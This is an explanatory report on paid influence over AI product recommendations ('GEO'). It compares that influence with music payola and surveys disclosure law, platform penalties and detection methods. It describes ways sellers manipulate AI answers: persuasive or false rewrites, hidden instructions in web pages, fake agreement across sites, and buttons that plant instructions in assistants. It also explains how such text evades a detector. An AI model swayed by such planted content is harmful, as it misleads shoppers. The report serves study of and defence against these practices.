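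Honest GEO can help small sellers and their customers when few others have written about a subject. In crowded markets, it gives small sellers a worse chance than the music lottery gives lesser-known artists. Buccafusco and García expect some famous artists to stay out of payola because they don't need it or would find it embarrassing. Large companies show no such reluctance about GEO. Shopify has published lists that rank itself, Samsung has run a sponsored campaign, and researchers at the bank Capital One developed the model that chose among rewriting methods. A small seller may also be competing for one of only three or four places in an answer, whereas about 245 songs a year appear on Today's Top Hits.

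The lottery also does less good when the prize is a product recommendation. Listeners can skip a dull song that wins a place on a big playlist, and the editors can replace it. But if a useless supplement wins a place in AI answers, its buyers may never find out that it doesn't work, and the seller can use the money from those sales to keep its place.

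## Which disclosure rules reach paid influence on AI answers

Disclosure rules work best when whoever receives a payment has to announce it. A radio station that takes money for playing a song knows about the payment and can tell its listeners. But when a chair maker pays a magazine for a place in a list and an AI recommender repeats the list, the AI company may not know about the payment, and the shopper may never see the magazine or any disclosure in it.

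Many countries forbid businesses to deceive consumers by any means, so existing law covers more paid influence on AI answers than it might seem to. These rules apply more easily to sellers, publishers and agencies than to AI companies, and they rarely ensure that someone reading an AI answer finds out who paid.

### Why payola law stops at broadcasting

American payola law relies on those who make or accept payments to disclose them to the station. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts* covers station employees, the people who pay them, and people who make or accept such payments while producing a programme for broadcast.

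A station can't protect itself by not asking about payments, because Section 317 of the U.S. Code's title on telecommunications requires it to use "reasonable diligence" to learn of them from its employees and from other people "with whom it deals directly" on a programme.

Spotify and ChatGPT have no such duties, because section 317 applies only to matter "broadcast by any radio station". NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, points out that Spotify holds no broadcast licence. Section 317 therefore doesn't require disclosure when a record label pays for a place on a Spotify playlist.

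Extending the law to AI companies word for word would help only a little. An AI company deals directly with its advertisers, and with any publishers and shops that license content to it, so it could ask them about payments. But it has no dealings with most of the websites its system reads, so it would learn of the chair maker's payment only if the magazine or the chair maker chose to report it.

### Endorsements and paid rankings

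NYU JIPEL argues that undisclosed payola on streaming services may be lawful because neither the broadcasting rules nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules on advertising cover it. One clear gap, it says, is that an influencer paid merely to use a song in the background of a video doesn't have to disclose the payment. But the FTC can act against deceptive practices in almost any business, so the gap may be narrower than the journal suggests.

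The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies this power to endorsements, which are promotional messages that consumers are likely to take for the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. An endorsement must come with a clear disclosure of any connection between the endorser and the seller that could affect how much people trust the endorsement and that a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect. The audience must be able to see the disclosure without clicking on anything.

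Under the guides, the seller is responsible, and so are the endorser and any agency or broker that knew or should have known about the deception. All of them normally know about the connection. It need not involve money, so a GEO agency that places praise for one client on another client's blog could be liable even if neither client pays the other. The guides are only the FTC's interpretation of the law, though, so the FTC would still have to prove that the practice was deceptive.

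Paid rankings get stricter treatment. In an example from the Federal Trade Commission (2025), a website ranks headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher places. The website is deceptive even if it never claims to be independent, and a manufacturer that pays may also be liable. Disclosing the payments would not stop the website from being deceptive, because they determine the order. If the website instead earned only commissions on purchases made through its links, and these did not affect the ranking, a clear disclosure would be enough.

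This example is very close to NicheRanker's offer of five "#1 Ranked" places for $260. A paid mention in a "best of" list, with no promise of a particular position, is less clear-cut. The publisher would at least have to disclose the payment, and if the list claimed to name the best products on merit, disclosure might not be enough.

The Federal Trade Commission has already brought one such case, against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. In 2020 its operators agreed to pay $350,000 to settle allegations that it had sold its rankings "to the highest bidder" while calling them objective. Of 126 reviews of LendEDU on Trustpilot, 90% came from employees, their families and friends, or other associates, and all of those gave five stars.

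According to a legal summary on Mondaq, LendEDU allegedly made companies pay more to keep or improve their positions. The only warnings to readers were a line of fine print at the bottom of the site and a list of paying companies on a page few people would visit.

The complaint also shows how a paid ranking can become an unpaid search result. People who searched Google for "best student loan refinance companies" saw LendEDU's picks in a featured snippet, a highlighted extract that Google had chosen without taking payment. An AI recommender does much the same when it repeats a paid list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued LendEDU and its three operators, who it said knew about the payments. The FTC's final order forbids them to misrepresent how payment influences their content.

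### When the search company takes the money

Search companies that sell places in their results have their own duty to disclose this. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised them in 2002 that failing to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones could be deceptive. In 2013 the staff sent updated letters to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local business. The FTC said then that the need to distinguish paid results would apply whatever form search took later.

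In the covering letter to specialised search engines, Engle (2013) also asked them to make clear if results depended even partly on "payment by a third party". An AI company that ranked office chairs partly by its commission on each sale, without saying so, would go against this advice. The letters are staff guidance and don't bind anyone by themselves, but they show how the FTC would probably argue such a case. In them, the FTC doesn't ask search companies to find out whether someone paid for the pages they list.

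### Companies that review their own products

Part of the Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it runs as a source of independent opinions on a category that includes its own products. The agency's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent to companies it suspected of breaking the rule, threatens civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

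The letter illustrates the ban with an earlier case about trampolines. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the sellers displayed the logos of supposedly independent bodies such as the "Bureau of Trampoline Review". The sellers ran these bodies' websites themselves, and each site recommended their trampolines.

A self-ranking list on a company's own blog is harder to challenge, because readers can see whose blog it is. Staff guidance from the Federal Trade Commission says that a clear notice of ownership may be enough if a site only implies that it is independent. A notice isn't enough if the site explicitly claims to be independent. The rule doesn't cover praise on someone else's website, which falls under the endorsement guides.

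### Europe, Australia and China

The European Union treats undisclosed paid placement in search results as unfair in every case, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it misled anyone. A 2019 directive added this ban to the EU's list of forbidden commercial practices. According to its preamble, payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale. An AI recommender that moved a chair up its list because the maker had offered a 12% commission instead of 5% would probably have to disclose that. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever the technology, which would count against a company that argued a written recommendation is not a search result.

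The preamble is about payments to the search provider. The chair maker's payment to a magazine falls under another item on the same list, which bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the content makes the payment clear. That ban applies to the seller, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that it doesn't apply to newspaper publishers, who are subject to national law instead.

EU law also requires online marketplaces and comparison sites to tell consumers the main factors behind their rankings. A 2019 regulation puts a similar duty on search engines and makes them explain how payment can affect a ranking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing that regulation, so the duty on search engines may not last, though the ban on undisclosed paid placement is in a different law. In any case, a general description of the ranking factors wouldn't tell a shopper that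 someone had paid for a particular recommendation.

Australian law covered a similar kind of paid ranking without a special disclosure rule. The hotel comparison site Trivago highlighted one offer for each hotel, and its television advertisements suggested it would help people find the cheapest price. The consumer regulator sued, and in 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago's software gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago per click. In 66.8% of listings, the software highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one. The court fined the company A$44.7 million in 2022.

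Trivago collected the fees, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and experts could use its data to work out how the algorithm behaved. An AI company that charged sellers for preference in its answers would be in the same position, but one whose AI repeated a magazine's list of paid placements would have no record of the fee.

China's rules put more responsibility on the AI company. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an analysis from a network of advertising lawyers, says most authorities and commentators think existing law covers abusive GEO. The Advertising Law prohibits false claims and requires sellers to identify their advertisements as such. Rules from 2023 also require companies that offer generative AI to the public to ensure that its output is lawful and truthful, whether or not they know anyone paid to influence it.

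A duty to be truthful would help against the invented Apollo-9 wristband, but it would do less about accurate, one-sided praise that the maker of a real wristband had paid for.

China may adopt more rules. GALA notes that when CCTV's Consumer Rights Day programme exposed abuses in targeted advertising about ten years earlier, the government revised the Advertising Law and ran several enforcement campaigns. Proposals following the 2026 broadcast include adding clauses on AI data poisoning to the competition law. China's market regulator adopted a notice on internet advertising on 15 April 2026, one month after that broadcast, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on deepening governance* (2026). The notice applies to platforms, advertisers and publishers, and took effect eight days later.

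### Two tests on streaming services

Two American cases test whether general consumer law can make streaming services disclose paid promotion, as payola law does for radio stations. The first began in November 2025, when Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber who prefers music outside the mainstream, sued Spotify. She claimed that it promised her playlists based on her taste but kept recommending artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber because of hidden commercial deals. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports that her suit mainly challenged Discovery Mode. She wanted the court to make Spotify disclose when payments or other commercial considerations influenced its recommendations.

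On 30 April 2026, a federal judge in New York sent *Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc* to private arbitration without deciding whether Discovery Mode deceives listeners (Koeltl, 2026). Capolongo had accepted Spotify's arbitration clause when she created her account, and again when she kept using the service after Spotify updated its terms. The judge also dismissed the claims she brought on behalf of other users.

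That leaves her with little reason to continue, because the arbitration service charges $215 to file a claim and she estimated her losses at $5 to $21. Koeltl replied that the court's filing fee is $405 and that the arbitrator can make the loser pay the costs. He recognised that her real complaint was the lack of incentive, but the Supreme Court allows companies to rule out class actions in their terms.

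Even if Capolongo wins, Spotify may not have to label anything for other listeners, because its terms bar the arbitrator from awarding relief that benefits anyone except the two parties. AI companies with similar terms could get similar results. The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews gives individuals no right to sue, so enforcement depends largely on public officials.

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, had started a broader inquiry on 22 April, eight days before the Capolongo order. He sent civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, to Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. The inquiry concerns undisclosed deals with labels, promoters or other third parties that improve a song's visibility, playlist placement or recommendation ranking. Texas Border Business' *Probe Opened Into Spotify, Apple Music, and Other Major Streaming Platforms* reports that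 the announcement's description of payola includes paying to appear on editorial or algorithmic playlists.

Texas has an easier case to make than a prosecutor would under the 1960 law. Frankel, Cobb and colleagues (2026), in *Texas Attorney General Targets Music Streaming “Payola”*, explain that under the state's consumer law the attorney general generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that consumers relied on what it said. One provision covers failing to disclose important information to get someone to buy. The demands are only requests for evidence and don't show that any service broke the law.

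Part of the dispute may be about who needs to know about paid promotion. Complete Music Update points out that Discovery Mode is public and has its own website. But listeners would have to go looking for it, and under the FTC's guides such a notice doesn't count as a clear disclosure. Complete Music Update also raises the possibility that labels receive promotion as part of licensing deals in which they accept lower royalties. If so, the payment would be recorded in a contract that Texas can demand.

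The services' records will be less useful for payments that bypass them. When an artist pays a curator through Playlist Push, Spotify has no invoice for the payment. If Texas succeeds, Frankel and colleagues expect its approach to spread to other companies that make money from rankings, which could include AI companies. The approach would still work best where the company itself had made the deal.

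### How a "sponsored" label disappears

Suppose the magazine obeys the law and prints "Sponsored by" at the top of its list of office chairs. An AI system could lose this label at four points:

1. The software that extracts text from the page may skip the label, especially if it is an image or sits outside the article.
2. The search index may store the page in separate passages. The system then retrieves the paragraph about the chair but not the top of the page.
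3. The model may read the label and leave it out when it condenses the page.
4. The model may combine the list with other sources and mention a sponsor without making clear which recommendation the sponsor paid for.

For a single source, the shopper's chance of learning about the payment is roughly:

chance that the page has a label × chance that the system retrieves it × chance that the answer repeats it

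If each of these were 80%, the shopper would find out about half the time. The first figure may be much lower in practice. It was under 10% for the advertisements Pouryousef and colleagues found in AI agents' tools, so most would reach users unlabelled even if every model repeated every label.

Nobody seems to have measured how often models drop sponsorship labels from web pages. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* explains that the loss is hard to see because an answer reads as organic even when payment influenced which pages the system retrieved, and outsiders usually can't inspect the index or its scores.

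Some related evidence suggests the problem could be common. Chatbots presented bixonimania as real even though at least one paper included a notice that it was made up. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, models often left out a sponsorship stated in their instructions. But those instructions came from a company that wanted to sell flights, and a model might treat a label on a magazine's page differently.

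A sponsorship label can affect an AI's answer even if the answer leaves it out. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a "Sponsored" badge made shopping agents slightly less likely to choose a product. A model could similarly give less weight to a sponsored article without any explanation in the answer. Counting only the labels that appear in answers would therefore miss some of their effect.

Researchers could measure fairly cheaply how often AI answers omit a sponsorship label. They could publish pairs of matching pages about invented products, label one page in each pair as sponsored, and ask AI systems about the products many times. Comparing the answers would show how often the label appeared and whether it changed the recommendation. If none of 100 answers that used a labelled page mentioned the sponsor, the true rate of such mentions would probably be below 3%.

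The Federal Trade Commission has already considered how a disclosure can get lost when an endorsement is reposted or averaged into a rating. In one of its examples, a clinic pays a tennis player for an endorsement and reposts the player's message. If the player's disclosure isn't clear in the repost, the clinic has to add its own. In another, customers receive a free product and $30 for a review. Even if each review carries a proper disclosure, people who see only the product's average star rating may also need a disclosure if the paid reviews noticeably raise that average.

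An AI answer resembles that average because it combines sources and removes their labels. In these examples, however, the clinic and the seller know about the payments. The Federal Trade Commission's guides also say that a disclosure is inadequate if people can see it on a computer but not on a phone. The FTC could extend this principle to a seller that pays for an article so that AI systems will repeat it, since the seller expects people to read the claim in an AI answer. That would be new, and the seller has no reliable way to make a model include the disclosure.

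### Four ways to influence the same recommendation

A chair maker can try to influence an AI recommendation in four ways, and disclosure law treats each of them differently.

| What the chair maker does | Who knows about it | Main American rules | What the shopper is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an advertisement from the AI company | The chair maker and the AI company | FTC advice on paid search results | That it is an advertisement, if the label is clear |
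| Buys a place in a magazine's list | The chair maker, the magazine and any broker | FTC endorsement guides | Nothing, unless the answer repeats the label |
| Ranks itself first on its own blog | Anyone who visits the blog | 2024 rule, if the blog claims to be independent | Who made the list, if the answer says so |
| Rewrites its product page to persuade the model | The chair maker | General ban on deception, if the text is misleading | Nothing |

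Advertisements are the easiest case because the AI company takes the money and controls what appears on the screen, so it can add a label itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found in May 2026 that the major services described their advertisements as clearly labelled and separate from the answer, though Google's could also appear inside AI Overviews in some countries. Regulators can also test a company's explicit promises. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after promising not to, the FTC could make much the same case as it did against LendEDU.

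Labels work less well if the advertiser pays for a slant instead of a mention. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* imagines a leading treadmill maker paying an AI company to suggest buying a treadmill. The brand's chance of being chosen is then:

chance that the answer steers the user to treadmills × chance that the user then picks this brand

If the brand sells half of all treadmills, raising the chance that a user buys a treadmill from 10% to 20% raises the chance that they buy the brand's from 5% to 10%, even if the answer doesn't name the brand. The AI company knows about the payment and would be deceiving users if it hid it, but no single sentence in the answer is obviously the advertisement.

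In the case of the magazine's list, the chair maker, the magazine and the broker all know about the payment, and the endorsement guides apply to all three. The FTC doesn't need to show that any AI system repeated the list, because an undisclosed paid endorsement can deceive the magazine's own readers. This makes the list the most promising case for a regulator. But winning might only get a label added to the magazine's page, and most people who get the recommendation from an AI system will never see it there.

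The chair maker pays nobody for placement on its own blog. If the blog is honest about who runs it, the company has probably complied with the 2024 rule. Readers are misled only when an AI answer presents the company's ranking as independent. The answer could avoid this by naming the chair maker as the source, which the system can usually tell from the web address. No specific American rule requires this. The FTC could argue that calling the ranking independent is deceptive in itself, but it would be asking a court to hold the AI company responsible for a careless summary that nobody paid for.

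Persuasive text on a product page is the hardest case for a disclosure rule. If every statement is true, the company has nothing it must disclose. If the company invents a satisfied customer, it violates the 2024 rule, which prohibits reviews and testimonials that misrepresent that the reviewer exists.

The rule is harder to apply to text that only the model sees, because it defines a testimonial partly by what consumers are likely to believe when they see the message. A regulator could instead rely on the general ban on deception, because the false claim reaches consumers through the answer. The company that wrote the text would probably be a better target than the AI company whose model was misled.

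### Gaps in the law and gaps in proof

The largest legal gap concerns AI companies whose answers are influenced by payments they didn't receive. In the United States, none of these rules clearly requires them to check whether anyone paid for the pages their systems read, or to pass on disclosure labels on those pages. China's duty to ensure truthful output comes closer, but a recommendation can be truthful and still depend on an undisclosed payment. No American regulator appears to have brought a case over a paid recommendation in an AI answer, so the limits of the general ban on deception are uncertain.

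Other problems would remain even if the law were perfect. A regulator has to find the payment, which may be in the records of a small broker abroad. It may also want to show that the payment changed the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = chance of recommending the product with the payment − chance without it

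Only the first can be measured by asking the AI system today. Measuring the second requires comparing today's answers with answers based on a version of the web, or of the ranking software, without the payment's effects. The AI company could make that comparison by removing the paid page from the results and asking again. An outsider usually can't, and even one who could would need hundreds of answers to detect a small effect, because answers vary so much.

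Investigators may also have trouble establishing what the shopper saw. The FCC asks people who report payola for the station's call sign and the date and time of the broadcast, details that other listeners could confirm. An AI answer may appear on one person's screen and never again in the same form. The AI company may have a copy, but a shopper who doesn't suspect a payment has no reason to file a complaint that could lead investigators to request it.

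A regulator can avoid much of this by focusing on the web page instead of the AI's answer. To act against the headphone website in the FTC's example, it would only need to prove that manufacturers paid for their rankings. A contract or an email could be enough, and brokers who advertise "#1 Ranked" spots have already published part of the evidence.

Lawmakers could deal with the lost labels separately by requiring AI companies to repeat any sponsorship notice on a page they use. The companies would need to know only what was written on the page, not who had paid whom. But if a label made products less likely to be recommended, the requirement would give publishers another reason to leave it off.

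## Which bans, penalties and detection methods carry over

Companies that run rankings can ban and punish manipulation without waiting for a regulator. Spotify forbids paid playlist placement and charges distributors for fake streams, and Google can remove pages from its search results for trying to manipulate its AI answers. Spotify's penalties work much better against bots than against bribes. Its strongest penalties carry over badly to AI because they depend on royalties, and AI companies usually don't pay sellers, so they have no payments to withhold.

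### Bans on buying playlist places

Spotify's terms forbid selling a playlist or accepting "any compensation, financial or otherwise" to influence its contents, as quoted in Hypebot's *Spotify Cuts Off Playlist Payola Service SpotLister*. Spotify also bars software developers from providing any compensation to raise play counts. When Spotify cut off the broker SpotLister's access to its data in 2018, SpotLister had to close.

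The effect on the trade was small. Hypebot counted more than a dozen competitors that carried on without Spotify's data, and no curator had reported losing an account for taking money. SpotLister denied selling placements. It said that only 8% of submissions had led to a placement and that curators had earned an average of $22 each in three months, which it considered too little to influence them.

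Spotify's guide for artists, *Artificial streaming*, prohibits services that promise streams or playlist places for money, but only advises artists to be "highly skeptical" of services that charge for a curator to consider a song. Playlist Push, which sells this second kind of service, was still in business in 2025.

### Fake streams and withheld royalties

Spotify is much stricter about artificial streams, which don't reflect a real wish to listen and often come from bots. It pays no royalties on the ones it detects, leaves them out of charts and public counts, and stops them from helping the song in recommendations. In serious cases it may remove the song.

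Since April 2024 Spotify has also charged distributors €10 per track for each month with flagrant artificial streaming, according to EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines*. EmuBands, a distributor, passes the charge on to the artist. Digdis, another distributor, says the charge applies when more than 90% of a track's streams in a month are artificial (*Artificial streaming on Spotify*).

Charging for fake streams adds little to the deterrent of withholding royalties. The reporters who invented the band Cl1ckba1t paid $40 for 10,000 fake streams, which would earn about $72 at the middle of Spotify's reported rates. If Spotify only withheld royalties, buyers would lose money on average once it caught more than 44% of such orders. Adding a charge of about $12 per caught order would lower that threshold to 38%.

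The best evidence that Spotify's defences work is the case of Michael Smith, who used bots to play AI-generated songs on several streaming services. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to VICE's *North Carolina Man Must Pay Back the Millions He Acquired* (2026). Spotify told Music Business Worldwide that it had paid only about $60,000 of the $10 million in the indictment, although it typically accounts for half of all streams. At that share, it would have paid about $5 million. However, the $60,000 is Spotify's own figure, and Smith may have sent more bots to services that were easier to fool.

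Apple Music also penalises distributors whose catalogues repeatedly show manipulation. MacTech's *Apple Music began making financial adjustments for repeat fraudsters* (2023) reports that half of the distributors Apple had flagged reduced manipulation by over 45%. Apple still found as many as 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025, less than 0.5% of all listening, according to RouteNote (2026). Apple then doubled its penalties (iDrop News' *Two Billion Fake Streams*). These figures count only the fraud that Apple detected.

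Streaming services can enforce these rules because they see every play and pay the royalties. Apple, for example, reviews suspicious streams before it pays out or compiles its charts. But neither Apple nor Spotify sees an artist pay a curator, and the plays that follow come from real people, so the strongest penalties apply to fake listening and not to payola itself.

### Google's rules for AI answers

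On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode (PPC Land, 2026). Schwartz's comparison of the old and new wording, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, shows that Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The forbidden practices didn't change, and several match what GEO agencies sell.

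| What a seller does | Google's position |
|---|---|
| Buys a link without a tag that tells search engines to ignore it | Forbidden as link spam |
| Uses software to publish many worthless pages, mainly to manipulate rankings | Forbidden as scaled content abuse |
| Hides text from people but not from the search engine | Forbidden |
| Shows the search engine a different page from the one people see, to mislead them | Forbidden as cloaking |
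| Puts an article on a respected site mainly to borrow its standing | Google may act against the page |
| Buys a mention without a link | Not specifically forbidden |
| Ranks itself first on its own blog | Not specifically forbidden |

A bought mention is the closest of these to payola. Google (2026) warns, in a guide for website owners announced the same month, that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The warning is in the guide's list of tactics that website owners can ignore, although PPC Land treats it as part of the spam policy. Google could still act against bought mentions, because its definition of spam is broad and it reserves the right to penalise practices it doesn't list. For now, a broker who sells unlinked places in "best of" lists can tell clients that no specific rule forbids the practice.

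Google may lower the ranking of a site that breaks its rules or remove it from results, and the site's owner can appeal. This also affects Google's AI answers, because a page can appear in them only if it is in Google's index and eligible for ordinary results. Removing a page from search therefore works much like removing a song from Spotify.

Google's reviewers can penalise pages that rely on the reputation of the site hosting them, but only in results shown outside the European Economic Area (EEA). Inside the EEA, Google may only rank that part of the site separately. BCN, a German advertising company, writes articles for AI systems and places them on sites such as Elle and Chip. Google allows advertorials meant for a site's own readers, but that description doesn't fit text written for a bot well. Even if Google objected to BCN's articles, it wouldn't impose this penalty in results shown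 to BCN's German audience.

Enforcement may also lag well behind the rules. PPC Land points out that Google released its first large update against unnatural links in 2012 but didn't have its current detection system in full use until 2022. Bought mentions may be harder to detect than bought links, because a link shows which website benefits.

### Other AI companies have less to take away

OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity don't seem to have published a comparable list of forbidden practices for the websites their systems read. In February 2026, Bing joined Google in warning against separate pages made for AI crawlers, but PPC Land describes the warning as informal. OpenAI's promise of independent answers concerns its own advertisers. ByteDance and Alibaba responded to the Apollo-9 exposé with assurances about their models rather than rules for sellers.

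An AI company that uses someone else's search index may benefit from that index's spam filter. It can't rely on the filter entirely, because Ahrefs found that ChatGPT also cites pages that don't show up in ordinary search. The company can still refuse to use particular pages, much as Spotify excluded more than 50 million spam tracks from its recommendations in 2026 without necessarily removing them from the service (EconoTimes, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, 2026).

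| Control in streaming | Does it carry over to AI answers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling places | Partly | Most publishers and brokers have no account with the AI company that they could lose |
| Cutting off data access | Partly | The company can block sellers who test text on its model, but they can use open models instead |
| Removing the song | Fully for a company with its own index, partly for others | A company without an index can ignore a page but can't remove it from the search results it buys |
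| Ignoring fake plays | Partly | The company can ignore mentions it knows sellers bought, but it has no record of how each one came about |
| Withholding royalties | Not at all | The company owes the seller no royalties |
| Charging the distributor | Not at all | No distributor stands between the seller and the company |

The last two rows would change for sellers whose products people can buy inside a chatbot. The AI company might then handle the customer's payment, and could suspend the seller or withhold the money. It still couldn't do either to the magazine that sold the seller a place in its list.

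### When a rival plants the evidence

A penalty can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. EmuBands has seen bot-driven playlists add songs without the artists' knowledge, and the artists were left with a €10 charge. The distributor TuneCore addresses the same complaint on its help page, telling artists who never paid for streams that Spotify's fraud team found a high number of artificial plays.

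These cases don't show that anyone set out to harm the artists, but framing an artist would be cheap, especially an obscure one. To push a song past a 90% threshold, a saboteur needs slightly more than nine fake streams for every real one. At the $4 per thousand that the Cl1ckba1t reporters paid, that costs about $36 for a song with 1,000 real streams a month and $3,600 for one with 100,000.

An AI company could create the same problem by demoting every product that appears in a paid list. A chair maker could then spend $260 on five of NicheRanker's "#1 Ranked" places for a competitor's chair to get it demoted. It would be safer for the AI company to ignore the list and leave the chair's ranking unchanged. That would remove the incentive for sabotage, but it would only weakly deter dishonest sellers, because they would lose only the fee.

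Spotify compromises by ignoring all the fake streams it detects and charging only for extreme cases. AI companies could copy this by ignoring suspicious mentions automatically and penalising a seller only when they have evidence of who paid, such as a broker's invoice.

Even a penalty against the page can punish the wrong party. Google warns that website owners are often unaware of spam that users post in their forums. If an AI company blocked a whole forum because of a few planted posts, it would also lose the honest posts.

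### Detecting text that argues

AI companies can also look for manipulation in the text itself, which has no real counterpart in music. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, describe a system that checks each product listing or web page before it can influence a ranking. It has four steps:

1. A language model acts as a judge and scores the text from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to choose the product.
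2. The system combines the scores, but in practice the highest one, *m*, decides. If *m* is at least 0.65, the total is at least 0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65). The system flags totals of 0.55 or more. Since the judge scores in steps of 0.1, one score of 0.8 is enough.
3. Two simpler checks look for strings of unnatural text and for listings that exaggerate their relevance, for instance by cramming in search terms.
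4. If any check raises a flag, the listing goes to the bottom of the ranking. The system records the reason so that the seller can appeal.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,152 attacks made with CORE, which used invented reasoning and reviews to move products from last place to first. The system detected 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. The share of attacked items that reached the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%.

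A company could also shorten or reword every listing before ranking it. On a smaller set of attacks, shortening blocked as many as SCI-Defense, and rewording blocked nearly as many. But these methods pushed between 4.0% and 4.5% of the honest items out of the top three, compared with only 0.6% for SCI-Defense. They also couldn't identify the manipulated listing.

Wrongly flagging even 1.2% of honest listings would cause trouble in a large shop. Suppose 1% of a million listings are manipulative and SCI-Defense catches 93% of them. It would correctly flag 9,300 listings and wrongly flag about 11,900, so more than half of the flagged listings would be honest. A company could use the flags to choose listings for human review, but automatic penalties would be hard to justify.

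The system also misses subtler methods. It detected only about 2% of rewrites in an authoritative tone and 3% of those with added statistics. The AI judge in GEO-BENCH had the same weakness. These rewrites moved products much less than CORE did. The soberly worded false claims in SafeGEO were far more effective, and SCI-Defense would probably miss many of them too, because its judge is designed to ignore whether a claim is true.

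Sellers who know about the detector can tone down their text to evade it. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of an honest description, most of the successful ones escaped detection. But the shortened attacks reached the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% for the full versions. A detector can therefore help even when sellers evade it, by forcing them to use weaker arguments.

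The results may overstate how well SCI-Defense works because the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, although a stronger model from the same family judged the text about as well. The research team also has a link to TopCited.ai, which already uses SCI-Defense.

SCI-Defense carries over only partly to paid placements in magazines. The judge might flag an honest review, because it also compares products and ends with a verdict, and could let a dull paid list through. Yu and colleagues' honest examples were mostly product listings, with some web passages, so the error rate for independent product reviews could be quite different.

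### Giving some sources less weight

An AI company can give less weight to a seller's opinion of its own product without analysing how persuasive the text is. The system would check whether a list's publisher also sells the product it ranks first, which the web address often reveals. It could still use the page for facts such as a chair's dimensions, for which the maker is usually the best source. The search specialist Lily Ray thinks Google already does something somewhat like this with lists whose publishers rank themselves first.

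This would work well against Shopify's lists on its own blog, but not against sellers who place their praise on other sites. First Page Sage already puts praise for its clients on other clients' websites. The web address then doesn't identify the seller, so the system must again infer whether anyone paid.

Limiting each website's influence on an answer would stop a seller from gaining more influence by adding pages to the same site. Suppose a system reads ten pages, three of them from one site. If every page counts equally, that site has 30% of the influence. If each site counts once and the other seven pages come from different sites, its share falls to 12.5%. Liu and colleagues got more citations by publishing more articles on one website, and such a limit could remove much of that benefit.

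It would do little against fake agreement between websites, which worked better than repetition in Chen and colleagues' tests. To catch such agreement, the system would have to detect that one seller was behind all the pages.

Limiting a page's share makes no difference when it is the only page about a subject. The system could instead require a second independent source before recommending a product, or at least tell the user that it found only one. Answers that used Guerra and colleagues' planted pages seldom included any warning. The drawback is that users would see the same warning about an honest new company as about a fake one.

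### Keeping instructions separate from web pages

Developers can also train a model to treat web pages as material to read, not instructions to follow. This already works well against the crudest attacks, since hidden instructions almost never succeeded in Chen and colleagues' tests. It helps much less against false evidence, which contains no instructions to ignore. Yu and colleagues argue that software that detects injected commands has the same limit, because a seller can sway a ranking without using any.

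"Summarize with AI" buttons need a different fix, because the assistant receives their instructions as if the user had typed them. The assistant could ask the user before saving a company as a trusted source, and show where the request came from.

### Checking answers from outside

Outsiders can look for paid influence the way a careful buyer would, by asking an AI system the same questions many times before and after a seller buys a placement.

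Small samples can mislead. Suppose a system recommends an office chair in 4 of 100 answers before a campaign and 7 of 100 afterwards. If the true rate didn't change, each of those 11 recommendations was equally likely to fall in either round. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 would then occur about 55% of the time, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

| Answers in each round | Recommendations before and after | Chance of a gap at least this large if nothing changed |
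|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 and 7 | About 55% |
| 1,000 | 40 and 70 | About 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 200 and 350 | Less than one in a billion |

An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 7% would need about 900 answers in each round, assuming the answers are independent. Asking one question 900 times shows only what happens with that question, so an audit of office chairs in general needs many different questions.

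A rise too large to be chance could still come from a model update or a good review, so the auditor also needs to track similar chairs whose makers bought no placements. Choosing at random which chairs receive placements would be a stronger test, but the auditor would have to buy the placements.

Auditors also need to test the version that shoppers use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, the chatbot and the API mostly used different websites, so an audit through the API could miss a page that influences shoppers. Testing the chatbot is slower, though, and its answers may vary with the user's history.

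Google's spam policy forbids automated queries without its permission, including those that check rankings. This makes it harder for sellers to test manipulative text, but also for researchers to find it. Without permission, researchers would have to enter their questions by hand, which Fishkin and O'Donnell's volunteers showed is feasible with enough people.
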